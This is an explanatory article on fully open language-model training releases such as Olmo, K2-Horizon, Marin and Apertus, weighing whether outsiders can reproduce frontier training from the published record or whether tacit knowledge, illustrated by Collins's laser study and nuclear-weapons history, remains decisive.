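# Open training reports and codebases, and whether outsiders can reproduce frontier AI training from them

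## How a large language model is trained, and what "fully open" means

Open training reports and codebases are the documents, software, data and logs that developers publish about how they built their large language models. A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. After further training, it can answer questions, write programs and operate other software. The companies that build the most capable models disclose little about how they make them. Other developers publish the finished model with a technical report. A few groups, mostly research institutes and universities, publish nearly everything, including the training text, the code and the records of the training run.

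Whether a competent team can train a strong model from the published record affects how inspectors could monitor an international agreement on AI. If a team can, the people able to do so are many and hard to trace. Otherwise, only the staff of a few laboratories have the ability, and inspectors could monitor the agreement partly by keeping track of them.

### From raw text to a finished model

A neural network consists of numbers called parameters, or weights, which training adjusts. A modern model has billions of them. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose, such as the number of layers, the size of each adjustment (the learning rate) and the amount of text the model processes between adjustments (the batch size). The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words that a program called a tokenizer turns into numbers.

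*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, for example, covers a whole project. It describes the development of six models stage by stage, the largest with 375 billion parameters.

Developers begin by collecting data. The team gathered web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. About 10 trillion tokens of its material are synthetic, meaning that programs, chiefly other language models, wrote or rewrote the text. Developers also filter what they collect, for quality and sometimes for legal reasons. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, by the Swiss team of Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), describes a pipeline that removes personal information and drops pages whose owners have opted out of crawling, even if an older crawl had already captured them.

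Training slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) advise engineers to settle on a tokenizer at the start, because changing it later makes every stored file useless, and processing two trillion tokens again can use up a project's whole allocation of computer time. The slides also warn against training on one data source after another. A model trained that way tends to forget the earlier sources, so each batch should draw on all of them in fixed proportions.

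Before the main run, developers test their choices on small models. In an ablation, they change one choice and hold the rest constant. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, trained versions of their model on 200 billion tokens each to see whether a gate added to one component helped. The average score rose from 49.86 to 50.33, so they kept it. Developers also train a series of models of growing size and extrapolate from the results. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, did this with its Delphi suite. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a copy of the suite's description, the team registered a forecast in advance for its largest model and came within 0.2% of the final training error, based on runs that used 300 times less compute. The K2 Team likewise chose its data mix by predicted scores at full size, because the mix that looks best in a small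 ablation may not be best for a large model.

Pre-training then takes most of the compute. The model predicts each next token in a stretch of text, and the training program slightly adjusts every parameter to reduce the error, called the loss. K2-Horizon's largest model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens this way. At intervals the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current parameters, so that engineers can resume training after a failure or start a separate experiment from it.

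Mid-training continues the same exercise on selected material. K2-Horizon's mid-training used about 1.9 trillion tokens of long documents, reasoning, code and records of software agents at work. It also lengthened the context window (the amount of text the model can take into account at once) from 8,000 tokens to 512,000. Most of the decline in the learning rate also happens during this stage, so the model's parameters settle while it trains on the better data.

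Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the outcome, and the training program strengthens the behavior that succeeded. Teams apply these techniques in different orders. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned first, then optimized for preferences and finished with reinforcement learning, whereas Xu and colleagues did reinforcement learning before preference optimization. The K2 Team trained five separate specialist models by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model in a few minutes, and then fine-tuned. Post-training the team's largest model took 13.3 days of running time.

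Evaluation happens throughout training, although most diagrams show it last. Engineers test checkpoints during pre-training to catch regressions, and they try to remove test questions from the training text so that the scores are meaningful. The K2 Team tested its merged model, found that it handled unfamiliar formats for agent software poorly, and aimed the final round of fine-tuning at that weakness.

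### Counting the compute

A simple formula gives the approximate size of a training run:

C = 6ND

C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), N the number of parameters that are active for each token, and D the number of tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. To pass one token forward, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. It then makes two calculations of the same size on the way back, one to carry the error signal through the layers and one to find the correction for each parameter, which adds 4N. For Delphi's largest model, 6 × 25 billion × 600 billion gives 9 × 10²² FLOP, close to the stated budget of 1 × 10²³.

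The two main model designs differ in how many parameters are "active", meaning used for a given token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model divides many of its layers into small sub-networks, called "experts", and a router sends each token to only a few of them. K2-Horizon's largest model has 192 experts in most of its layers and uses eight of them for any one token, plus one that it uses for every token. Engineers write its size as 375B-A23B, for 375 billion parameters in total and about 23 billion active.

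A model's total parameter count is a poor guide to how much compute its training took. By the formula, pre-training the 375B-A23B model took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The dense 32B model in the same family is less than a tenth of the size but took about 4.3 × 10²⁴, twice as much, because it uses all of its parameters on every token and was trained on more tokens (22 trillion).

The formula also ignores the part of the attention calculation that grows with the length of the text, and it does not fit reinforcement learning well, where the model must generate its own attempts before learning from them. It does not count experiments and failures either, so a project uses more compute in total than 6ND gives for its final model. For example, the 6.437 trillion tokens Marin reports for its 32B model exclude diagnostic restarts and one abandoned attempt at the final phase.

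### Levels of release

Developers of closed models let people use them through a website or a programming interface but release neither the weights nor the architecture. Liu and colleagues name GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples. Open-weight models such as GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 can be downloaded, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, study and further train them. Their developers disclose the training text and the complete recipe only in part or not at all. Fully open releases add the training data and code, according to *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle.

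The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has set requirements for AI that fall somewhere between these two. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition requires a model to come with the code used to derive its parameters and with "data information". InfoQ (2024) quotes Yann Dietrich, who explains that term as enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. An early draft of the definition, version 0.0.8, also said that this person might use "the same or similar data". A developer can therefore meet the definition without releasing the training text if they describe it in enough detail.

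The Open Source Initiative defends this in its answers to common questions, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. It argues that open source means access to the form in which people prefer to modify a system, which for ordinary software is the source code. People who modify a trained model, however, often start from the weights rather than the training data. The argument is sound for modification but weaker for checking or repeating the training. Liu and colleagues object that without the corpus and its processing, outsiders can neither fully reproduce a result nor find out whether test questions had leaked into the training text.

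Readers interpret the definition differently. A slide from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices, summarizes the data requirement as a complete list of the training data and the actual dataset "when allowed". That is stricter than the definition's wording, which requires information about the data.

The European Open Source AI Index, a database supported by the Dutch Research Council, scores models on separate criteria for availability, documentation and access instead of applying a single threshold. It treats data as its own criterion and distinguishes the data used to train the base model (the model before post-training) from the data used to train the version that users get. This is useful because a developer may publish one and withhold the other.

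Groups that call their models fully open don't all mean the same thing. In *Olmo 3*, Ai2 defines it as making public the training data, code and weights, along with the "model flow", which is every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency needed to create the model. Xu and colleagues count five axes of openness (weights, data, code, recipes and values) and publish a charter of the principles that guide their model's behavior. The K2 Team releases its 21.6 terabytes of pre-training data, but for mid-training and post-training it releases pipelines that others can use to generate such data again. Marin describes itself as an open lab and posts its experiments as they happen, including mistakes. A definition that covers all of these is that a fully open model comes with its weights, its training code, and either its training data or an exact recipe for rebuilding it, usually along with intermediate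 checkpoints and logs.

### The main fully open families

Six families account for most of the recent work. The table lists the latest releases found up to early December 2026, with compute calculated from C = 6ND using the token counts shown. It includes two Olmo releases because the newest, described in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, is a set of small research models that does not replace the larger Olmo 3. The Olmo 3 token count comes from a news summary, Particle News' *Allen Institute for AI Releases Olmo 3 With Full Model Flow Transparency*, which gives a 5.9-trillion-token mix drawn from a corpus of 9.3 trillion. The Marin date is based on Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), which reports that the project trained the model over the preceding summer.

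| Family | Release | Date | Sizes | Pre-training tokens | Compute, largest model (FLOP) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Olmicro | November 2026 | 275M to 2.7B | 0.42T to 5.07T | 8 × 10²² | Ai2 |
| Olmo | Olmo 3 and 3.1 | November and December 2025 | 7B, 32B | 5.9T | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Ai2; Particle News |
| K2 | K2-Horizon | November 2026 | 0.9B to 375B-A23B | 5.03T (0.9B), 15.1T (375B), about 22T (others) | 2.1 × 10²⁴ (the 32B: 4.3 × 10²⁴) | *K2-Horizon* |
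| Marin | Marin 32B | by December 2025 | 32B | 6.4T, all phases | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Marin |
| Apertus | Apertus 1.5 | October 2026 | 8B, 70B | 15T, then 4T (8B) or 2T (70B) | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | Xu and colleagues |
| SmolLM | SmolLM3 | 2025 | 3B | 11.2T | 2.0 × 10²³ | Ai2 |
| Instella | Instella-MoE | September 2026 | 16B, of which 2.8B active | 7.1T | 1.2 × 10²³ | Liu and colleagues |

SmolLM comes from the company Hugging Face and Instella from the chip maker AMD. The other families come from institutes, universities or, in Marin's case, an open community. The training run that used the most compute produced Apertus's 70B model, which has less than a fifth as many parameters as K2-Horizon's largest model. The team built Apertus 1.5 by further training the models it had released in September 2025 on text, images and audio, so most of the compute was used to train the first version. At the low end of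 compute, Ai2 trained the 2.7B Olmicro in about a week on 128 graphics processors, and the smallest Olmicro in about a day on eight processors.

Ai2 has kept releasing individual components as well as models. Its news page lists Olmo-core 3, software for training large mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, under October 2026. It lists no new generation of the main Olmo series between August and November.

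### Three meanings of "reproduce"

Claims that outsiders can or cannot reproduce a model often talk past each other, because the word covers three different achievements.

The narrowest kind of reproduction is to run a release again and obtain the same model. This takes more than the same data and code. Computers round off when they add, so the order in which thousands of chips combine their results changes the last digits, and small differences can grow over a long run. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, describe the task as controlling every source of variance in a massively distributed system. The more modest rule in the slides from Argonne National Laboratory covers only the data, and requires the same random seed, files and mixture weights to yield the same batch on every processor in every run.

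Anyone repeating Marin 32B would also have to restart the run, try another optimizer and change the architecture partway through, as the team did. An exact repeat of K2-Horizon looks feasible for pre-training at most. The data for later stages would have to be generated again, and pipelines that rely on language models are very unlikely to produce the same text twice. An exact repeat would show that the record is complete, but it would produce a model that anyone can already download.

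More often people mean repeating a method with their own data and hardware. This roughly matches the Open Source Initiative's "substantially equivalent system", though "substantially" leaves room for dispute about whether an attempt has succeeded. Teams routinely repeat parts of each other's methods. The K2 Team took the depth and width of three of its dense models from Qwen3, a model family by the Chinese company Alibaba. Liu and colleagues followed the expert design of DeepSeek-V3 and trained on AMD chips. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 were both released with open weights and a technical report, so other teams could learn from them even though the training data stayed private.

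The broadest meaning is reaching the same capability by any route. A team may use a different architecture, spend more compute, or train on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation). On a small scale, the 2.7B Olmicro roughly matches SmolLM3, a 3B model from another developer, on Ai2's own tests, with a different recipe and less than half the tokens. For an agreement that limits what AI systems can do, this is the meaning that matters, since a team evading the limits would not need anyone's original data or weights. Exact re-runs and borrowed methods matter here only insofar as they teach people how to train a model that capable.

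## The view that the published record is enough for a competent team

Several developers of fully open models believe that a competent team with enough hardware can train a strong language model from what others have published. Marin, which the Stanford professor Percy Liang and the engineer David Hall started in 2024, comes closest to stating this. According to the Google Open Source Blog, the project tests whether small teams can train serious models with open software and data, given good tools, reliable computers and a transparent process. LLM360, the open research group behind the first K2 model, lists knowledge transfer among its aims. The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi continues the K2 series. Ai2 and the Swiss AI Initiative, which develops Apertus, publish their data, code and recipes so that others can repeat and extend their work. This aim assumes less than Marin's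 hypothesis does, since a team might be able to repeat a published model but not train a better one.

The view assumes that developers have documented every stage of training somewhere, that outsiders can use these documents without help from the people who wrote them, and that public inspection reveals any errors in the documents or code. If all three assumptions are true, a group of good engineers with enough chips does not need to hire anyone from a leading laboratory.

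### How much of the process is on record

For pre-training, the first premise is largely true. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, documents the project's largest model down to the starting values of its weights. The model has 48 layers, and most of its parameters sit in 384 experts per layer, of which eight process any given token. Dial also gives the formula for the learning rate, which the team fitted to the results of smaller runs:

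learning rate = 0.087571 × T^(−0.3461) × W^(−0.3448) × √B

T is the number of training tokens, W is the model's width, and B is the number of tokens it processes per step. For 18 trillion tokens, a width of 6,144 and 46.1 million tokens per step, the formula gives about 0.00076. The team multiplies this by 13/3 for most of the model's weights, which a different optimizer adjusts. Anyone with a calculator can repeat this calculation. Hall (2026) recalls in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the team had more or less guessed such settings for Marin 32B a year earlier.

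The record is thinner for post-training. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes work on Snowball, a Marin model with 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active. Feuer writes that everything needed to reproduce it is public on GitHub and Discord. But he also reports that open reinforcement learning software is less mature than what the leading laboratories use, and that very little good reinforcement learning data is public. Other young companies buy such data from brokers and build their own software. By Marin's own evaluation, Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of its size.

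A complete record can still be hard to use. Marin's record is spread across issue threads, dashboards and chat messages, and the project recommends that newcomers start with a program that answers questions about this material.

### K2-65B and the missing recipe for Llama 2

Meta released the weights of Llama 2 70B in 2023 but kept its training data private. In 2024 LLM360, working with the Mohamed bin Zayed University and the company Petuum, released K2, a 65B model, which it presented as a guide to training models of that class. LLM360's model card, *K2*, describes the model as fully reproducible and claims that it outperforms Llama 2 70B with 35% less compute.

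The compute claim can be checked with the 6ND estimate of training compute. K2 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama 2 70B trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. By this estimate, K2 used about 35% less compute.

The performance claim is less certain, because the card also describes the results as "in line with" Llama 2 70B, but even this weaker claim is useful evidence. Meta's data was unavailable, so the team assembled its own mix from public collections. Filtered web pages from the RefinedWeb collection made up 47% of the main mix. Another 10% was Wikipedia, which the team repeated six times, and the rest was mainly scientific papers, code, books and legal texts. The team published the exact order in which the model processed this text, along with intermediate checkpoints and step-by-step tutorials.

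K2 therefore reproduces Llama 2 only in the broadest sense discussed earlier, because it reached similar capability by another route. It shows that private data was not essential for a model of that quality. However, Llama 2 was no longer Meta's best open-weight model when K2 came out, and what was enough to match it may not be enough to match a newer one. The tutorials are meant for outside teams, and evidence that such teams can succeed has to come from their own results.

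### How one release feeds the next

A team can borrow model design and training data from published work, as Marin's developers did for their first model, which has 8 billion parameters. According to Marin's retrospective, they copied the layer sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and used the Llama 3 tokenizer. They took their first data mix from DCLM, a research project that compared ways of filtering web text. The mix was 92.6% DCLM web pages, 6.1% code and 1.3% mathematical material.

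After 3.78 trillion tokens, the DCLM text was running low. The developers lowered the learning rate and, following Ai2's practice with Olmo 2, brought in better data, much of it from the collection Ai2 had released with that model. They then found they had more computer time than expected, so they raised the learning rate again and switched to Nemotron-CC, a large collection of filtered and partly rewritten web text from the chip maker Nvidia. They trained on Nemotron-CC and some code until the run reached 11.1 trillion tokens. In the last phase, which ended at about 12.75 trillion, Nemotron-CC made up 70% of the mix. By Hall's count, the finished model matched or exceeded Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests.

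For its 32B model, Marin deliberately kept the Nemotron-CC mix and the training schedule from its 8B model, according to its retrospective on the run. Most of this worked at the larger size, but a period of instability forced the team to change the architecture.

Borrowed advice did not always work, though. The DCLM paper recommended a learning rate of 0.002, but Marin's run became unstable at that value and the team halved it. The team also tested new data with a method from Llama 3 and Olmo 2, which briefly continues training a mostly trained model on 70% ordinary text and 30% candidate data. None of the candidates improved task scores. The team concluded that carefully written text, such as scientific papers and encyclopedia articles, contains few of the question-and-answer patterns that are common on the wider web and tests rely on. When they replaced half of the candidate data with FLAN,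 a collection of tasks with answers, most candidates did better than ordinary text alone. A team that had followed the published method without running its own comparisons would have discarded useful data.

A German consortium relied even more on existing work. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes its model, Soofi S, which uses the design of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged. The consortium also used Nvidia's training software, because it already supported that design reliably. It chiefly contributed the data, which included an unusually large share of German. It trained the model on about 27 trillion tokens between 24 March and 13 May 2026, using up to 512 Nvidia B200 chips. Soofi S has about 3.2 billion active parameters, so the run took roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the compute of Olmo 3 32B. On the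 consortium's own tests, it still scored higher than Olmo 3 32B and Apertus 70B in both German and English.

Soofi S is stronger evidence for the second premise than Marin's reuse of its own earlier work, because the people who trained the model hadn't designed it. They were not beginners, though. They mention that they already had their own open-source training system, which they chose not to use for this run.

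### Forecasts before training

Marin also publishes forecasts of how its large runs will turn out. These forecasts help show whether the published recipe is complete. If success depended on an engineer's intuition about the run, nobody could calculate the result in advance from small models.

The method begins with many small training runs at several compute budgets. At each budget, the engineers vary the size of the model. A larger model leaves compute for fewer tokens, so somewhere in between is the size with the lowest loss. They then fit a curve, known as a scaling law, through the best results. A common form is

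L = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C the compute and E the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The small runs determine E, A and α. The engineers calculate L for the large budget, publish the number and only then start the large run. Fixing the number beforehand, or preregistering it, prevents them from choosing a flattering curve afterwards.

The most accurate forecast so far, for Delphi's 25B model, came within 0.2% of the final loss. It was based on small models that used about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. According to FriendliAI's copy of the suite's description, the suite also includes repeated runs with different random seeds, which help separate a real forecasting error from chance. A second calculation converts the predicted loss into expected scores on tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics.

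The next forecast was a loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, trained on one trillion tokens (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The result was within 1% of that, according to Hall, but a 1% difference in loss can correspond to a considerable amount of compute, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Snowball's pre-training also ended within 1% of its target, Dial reports, and neither run had a loss spike. Other groups outside the largest companies also report stable runs. For example, Trinity Large, a 400B model, had no spikes in 17 trillion tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

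Marin publicly began its largest training run in August 2026. The model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Training it took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND estimate, more than twenty times as much as either of the two earlier mixture-of-experts runs. Open Athena (2026), in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, calls it the largest open and live training run in history. That is plausible among runs that anyone could watch as they happened, but the 70B Apertus model took nearly three times as much compute to train.

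The team again published a forecast, this time of the model's score on Paloma, a standard set of texts for measuring how well a model predicts language. It based the forecast on runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena describes the forecast as a lower bound on performance, because the team intended to keep improving the model during training. The team did change the data mix partway through. This makes the forecast a weaker test than Delphi's, since a better result could come from the changes rather than from a good prediction. In early September, Hall wrote that the run was matching the team's predictions and going "almost boringly well". Pre-training ended on 5 November, almost four weeks before the announced date.

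This calm was partly the result of the team's caution. Dial explains that the team had a December deadline and wanted above all to avoid a failed run, so it stayed close to the designs of its two earlier mixture-of-experts models. In his view, a laboratory that is still approaching the frontier loses only a little if its model is slightly worse than planned, whereas a company that wants to be its users' first choice has to match the best models. The forecasts therefore support the view that the published record is enough for teams that follow the frontier at some distance, but they provide little evidence about whether the same methods would work with an untried design.

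### Who finds the errors

Marin's 8B team trained on 2.7 trillion tokens before noticing that it was using an outdated setting for encoding word positions. In the first attempt at the final phase of Marin 32B, a stored mathematics dataset contaminated the training text, and the procedure for shuffling documents caused a shift in the loss. Before the 535B run, the engineers found that a calculation across several chips went wrong about once in 10,000 steps, and only in one run out of ten.

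Marin's own staff found the error in all these cases, so the cases do not establish the third premise, that public inspection finds errors. They support a weaker claim, that a public record spares the next team from having to rediscover the same error.

One fault shows both how this works and its limits. The 8B team at first left out the z-loss, a small penalty that keeps the model's raw output scores from growing too large. Much later, in a side experiment, the loss crept upward as the learning rate fell. Neither resetting the optimizer nor removing another penalty helped. The team then measured the size of the weights throughout the network and discovered that those in the output layer were growing out of control. Adding the z-loss with a coefficient of 0.0001 solved the problem. The 535B recipe includes the same penalty with the same coefficient, and Dial found that long runs still failed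 without it, although a newer optimizer already limited the output layer's weights.

A stranger can now copy that solution in one line of code, but the search that led to it is harder to copy. Dial's advice for finding unknown problems is to use the hardware as much as possible in the month before launch and to look through many charts by hand, including for things one did not set out to find. Readers of this published advice still have to know when a chart looks wrong.

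### Experienced people and the question of novices

The best-known fact supporting this view is that one person kept Marin 32B's training going on most days. Google, which supplied the chips, published this account, which praises the chips and software at length. It also says that this person worked mostly on other Marin projects at the time, and that the achievement didn't depend on heroic effort.

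Hall remembers the period differently. He writes that "one FTE is actually not enough" (one full-time employee) to look after a large run on makeshift infrastructure, and that much of Marin's work had depended on "improvisation and heroics". His remarks about being unable to take a proper holiday imply that he was that employee. If so, the one person was a founder of the project who had already trained its 8B model. Liang is also an insider. The speaker's biography for his talk *Marin* (2026) lists two companies he co-founded and HELM, a widely used system for evaluating language models. The small headcount shows that training a good model takes fewer people than the author lists of large companies suggest, but not that beginners could do it.

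Marin has since joined Open Athena, a non-profit founded in 2024 to bring frontier AI to universities, and grown from one full-time employee to ten in about a year. The 535B run had a lead for the model and its recipe (Dial), another for much of the data and evaluation, and someone to coordinate the experiments. A grant from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori paid for the run's computing on 768 Nvidia GB200 chips. Open Athena says the cost of compute prevents most academic groups, and even most companies, from training at this scale, so in arguing for openness it assumes that a team already has the hardware.

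Two details from the launch suggest that Marin's know-how is no longer held only by individuals. Hall missed the preparations because of a holiday and then a long illness, and the work barely slowed. During that time the team also moved its whole training system from Google's chips to Nvidia's. Mark Muchane, who had joined only weeks before, worked on both the data pipeline and the low-level training code. But in both cases colleagues who knew the system were there to help, and Hall does not describe Muchane as new to the field.

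The view concerns competent teams, so the experience of these staff does not refute it. But it is still unclear how many teams count as competent, and anyone trying to keep track of them needs to know that. The published cases are also a biased sample, because teams that fail have little reason to write a report. A direct test would give a cluster and the public record to capable engineers who had never trained a large model, forbid them to consult anyone who had, and compare their result with a target loss set in advance. The K2, Marin and Soofi projects were not tests of this kind, because they all started with people who knew more than those engineers would.

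## The view that the decisive skill lies in people: tacit knowledge

According to a second view, the K2, Marin and Soofi teams could use the published record only because of the experience they already had. The view rests on the idea of tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use but have not written down or cannot write down. If the view is right, a newcomer with a large cluster and every published technical report would still get stuck, and only people who have done the work could help.

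The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in Britain who turned to philosophy. *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For instance, someone can recognize a friend's face in a crowd without being able to list the features that identify it. According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Polanyi also had a political reason for stressing this. He feared that governments would try to plan research, and officials could not direct science if scientists' knowledge was too personal for them to possess. This motive doesn't make his claim false, but it gave him little reason to separate what people cannot write down from what they simply haven't written down.

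### The laser that nobody built from the literature

The best-known evidence comes from the British sociologist Harry Collins. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed the spread of a new gas laser from one laboratory to others. Earlier gas lasers worked only at low pressure, because at higher pressure the current collapsed into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this by sending very short pulses of current across the tube instead of along it, and announced the "TEA" laser in early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

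In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories, five in university departments and two belonging to the government, that had built such a laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later visited the North American laboratories where the technique had come from. The British scientists had journal articles, preprints and internal reports. Several people had tried to build the laser from these alone, but none of those Collins spoke to had succeeded. The laboratories that got a laser working had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had exchanged staff with it. In two cases, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

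In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives one reason written sources misled people. A circuit diagram shows a wire between a large capacitor and the upper electrode, but not how long the wire may be. Someone working from the diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, but the wire then had to be so long that its inductance, which resists rapid changes in current, stopped the laser from working. People who had visited another laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

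Experts also passed on requirements that turned out not to matter. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that these had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice could not make the electrodes. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that better cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000.

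The study is better evidence that some knowledge had not been written down than that it could not be. Some of the scientists withheld information. Those competing for grants would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article never contains enough for anyone else to do the work. The early articles served mainly to establish who had been first, but a later one included scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American laboratory telephoned its authors to check the tolerances before trying to follow it, and Collins did not yet know whether the attempt would succeed. He also acknowledges that a new experimental field suits his argument unusually well.

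### Could nuclear weapons be forgotten?

If people carry the necessary skill, it can disappear when they stop practising and train no successors. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if people stopped making atomic bombs for long enough, perhaps two generations, a country that wanted the bomb would have to reinvent much of it, even with the old drawings.

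A fuller version of the argument, in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, begins with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The physics was largely in place by 1943. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, had thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems. By the end of the war the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and making detonators fire at the same instant.

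MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current or former staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but still relied on judgment to decide which parts of the output to trust. They considered a prediction of explosive yield pretty good if the measured yield came within 25% of it. By their account, a newcomer with a suitable physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, and the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One designer tried to put what he knew into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't.

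The record of countries that tried to copy a nuclear bomb is harder to interpret, because the time a programme takes is a poor measure of how much tacit knowledge it lacked. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but they still had to repeat the calculations and experiments, and took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Pakistan reportedly received a tested Chinese design and needed several years to master it. Britain had more than twenty veterans of Los Alamos, yet it took five years, longer than the Soviet Union. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute this partly to scarce resources and obstruction within the British government.

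They also raise several difficulties with their own argument. Nearly every programme had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium while it worked on the design, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. Every foreign programme's first test appears to have succeeded, which is surprising if the essential skill was local to Los Alamos. The physicists of 1943 may have lacked ordinary written knowledge from metallurgy and engineering rather than tacit skill. Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to praise their own judgment. However, the laboratories' computer specialists also considered the computer programs insufficient, though they might have been expected to defend them.

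The two sociologists therefore qualify their conclusion. A future team would know that the bomb is possible, which would help it decide where to direct its effort and when to persist. It could draw on related skills from nuclear power and conventional explosives, and nobody can rule out an easier route to a crude weapon. An American experiment explored part of that last possibility. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to produce a credible design using only unclassified sources. They produced one, but they did not have to cast, machine or test anything, and the other programmes had most of their trouble with this practical work.

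Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme but makes it slower, more expensive and more prone to early failure. He also points out that tacit knowledge doesn't stay tacit forever. PCR, a method of copying DNA, once worked in each laboratory only for a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine for it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, likewise treats the loss of skill as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with changes to materials, institutions and the meaning people attach to the weapons.

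### Three kinds of tacit knowledge in model training

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. Each has a counterpart in language model training.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but do not, because they want to keep it secret, do not realize that others lack it, or have no reason to make the effort. The length of the laser's wire is an example. In model training, much of this knowledge concerns failed experiments. A technical report describes the final recipe, while the engineers also remember the changes that did nothing or ruined a run. They seldom write these up, because a failed idea earns little credit and the account might save a competitor some compute. Newcomers then repeat the failures, though each lesson may take only a sentence to pass on. Marin discovered by trial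 that a published learning rate was twice what its run could tolerate, and anyone who had already tried it could have warned the team.

Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain, and the usual example is riding a bicycle. Physics gives a rule for staying upright in a steady turn:

curvature = g × tan(lean angle) / speed²

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, and curvature is one divided by the radius of the turn. At a given angle of lean, a rider going twice as fast must turn a quarter as sharply. Nobody learns to ride by calculating this, because nobody could do it quickly enough, but an engineer can build a machine that calculates it in time.

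The nearest equivalent in model training is judging from a loss curve whether a run is in trouble. On a healthy run, the loss falls quickly at first and then slowly, with constant small fluctuations. A sudden jump may disappear by itself or may mean that the run is failing, and a slow upward drift can be more serious than a spike. Engineers must decide whether to wait, return to an earlier checkpoint or change the recipe, and they learn to judge this by watching many runs. The skill isn't physical, so it fits Collins's category only loosely. But as with the bicycle, a program can follow a rule even when a person can't state one. A loss curve is only a series of numbers, and even a simple alarm can catch some faults, though AI agents may or may not be able to acquire the rest of the judgment.

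Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part. To cycle in traffic, for example, a rider must know when drivers are likely to give way, which differs between cities and changes over time. Collins thinks this kind of knowledge is the hardest to make explicit. Among researchers, it includes knowing what counts as a good result. The Instella team kept a design change for a gain of about half a point. Repeated runs could show how much of that gain was due to chance. But the field's current standards determine how many repeats are enough and which tests researchers still trust, and a written guide to these standards would soon be out of date. A team that only wants a capable model can ignore some of them, since it does not have to satisfy reviewers. It still needs to choose tests that measure what it wants, or it will use its compute to improve the wrong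 thing.

### New failures at a new scale

People who train models also argue that experience matters because larger runs fail in ways that smaller ones did not. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, a post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, relays a conversation with an unnamed person. The writer asked whether training runs fail in a handful of ways that a laboratory can learn to prevent, or whether each new scale brings its own problems. The other person seemed to think the latter, and added that numerical errors alone could take many forms.

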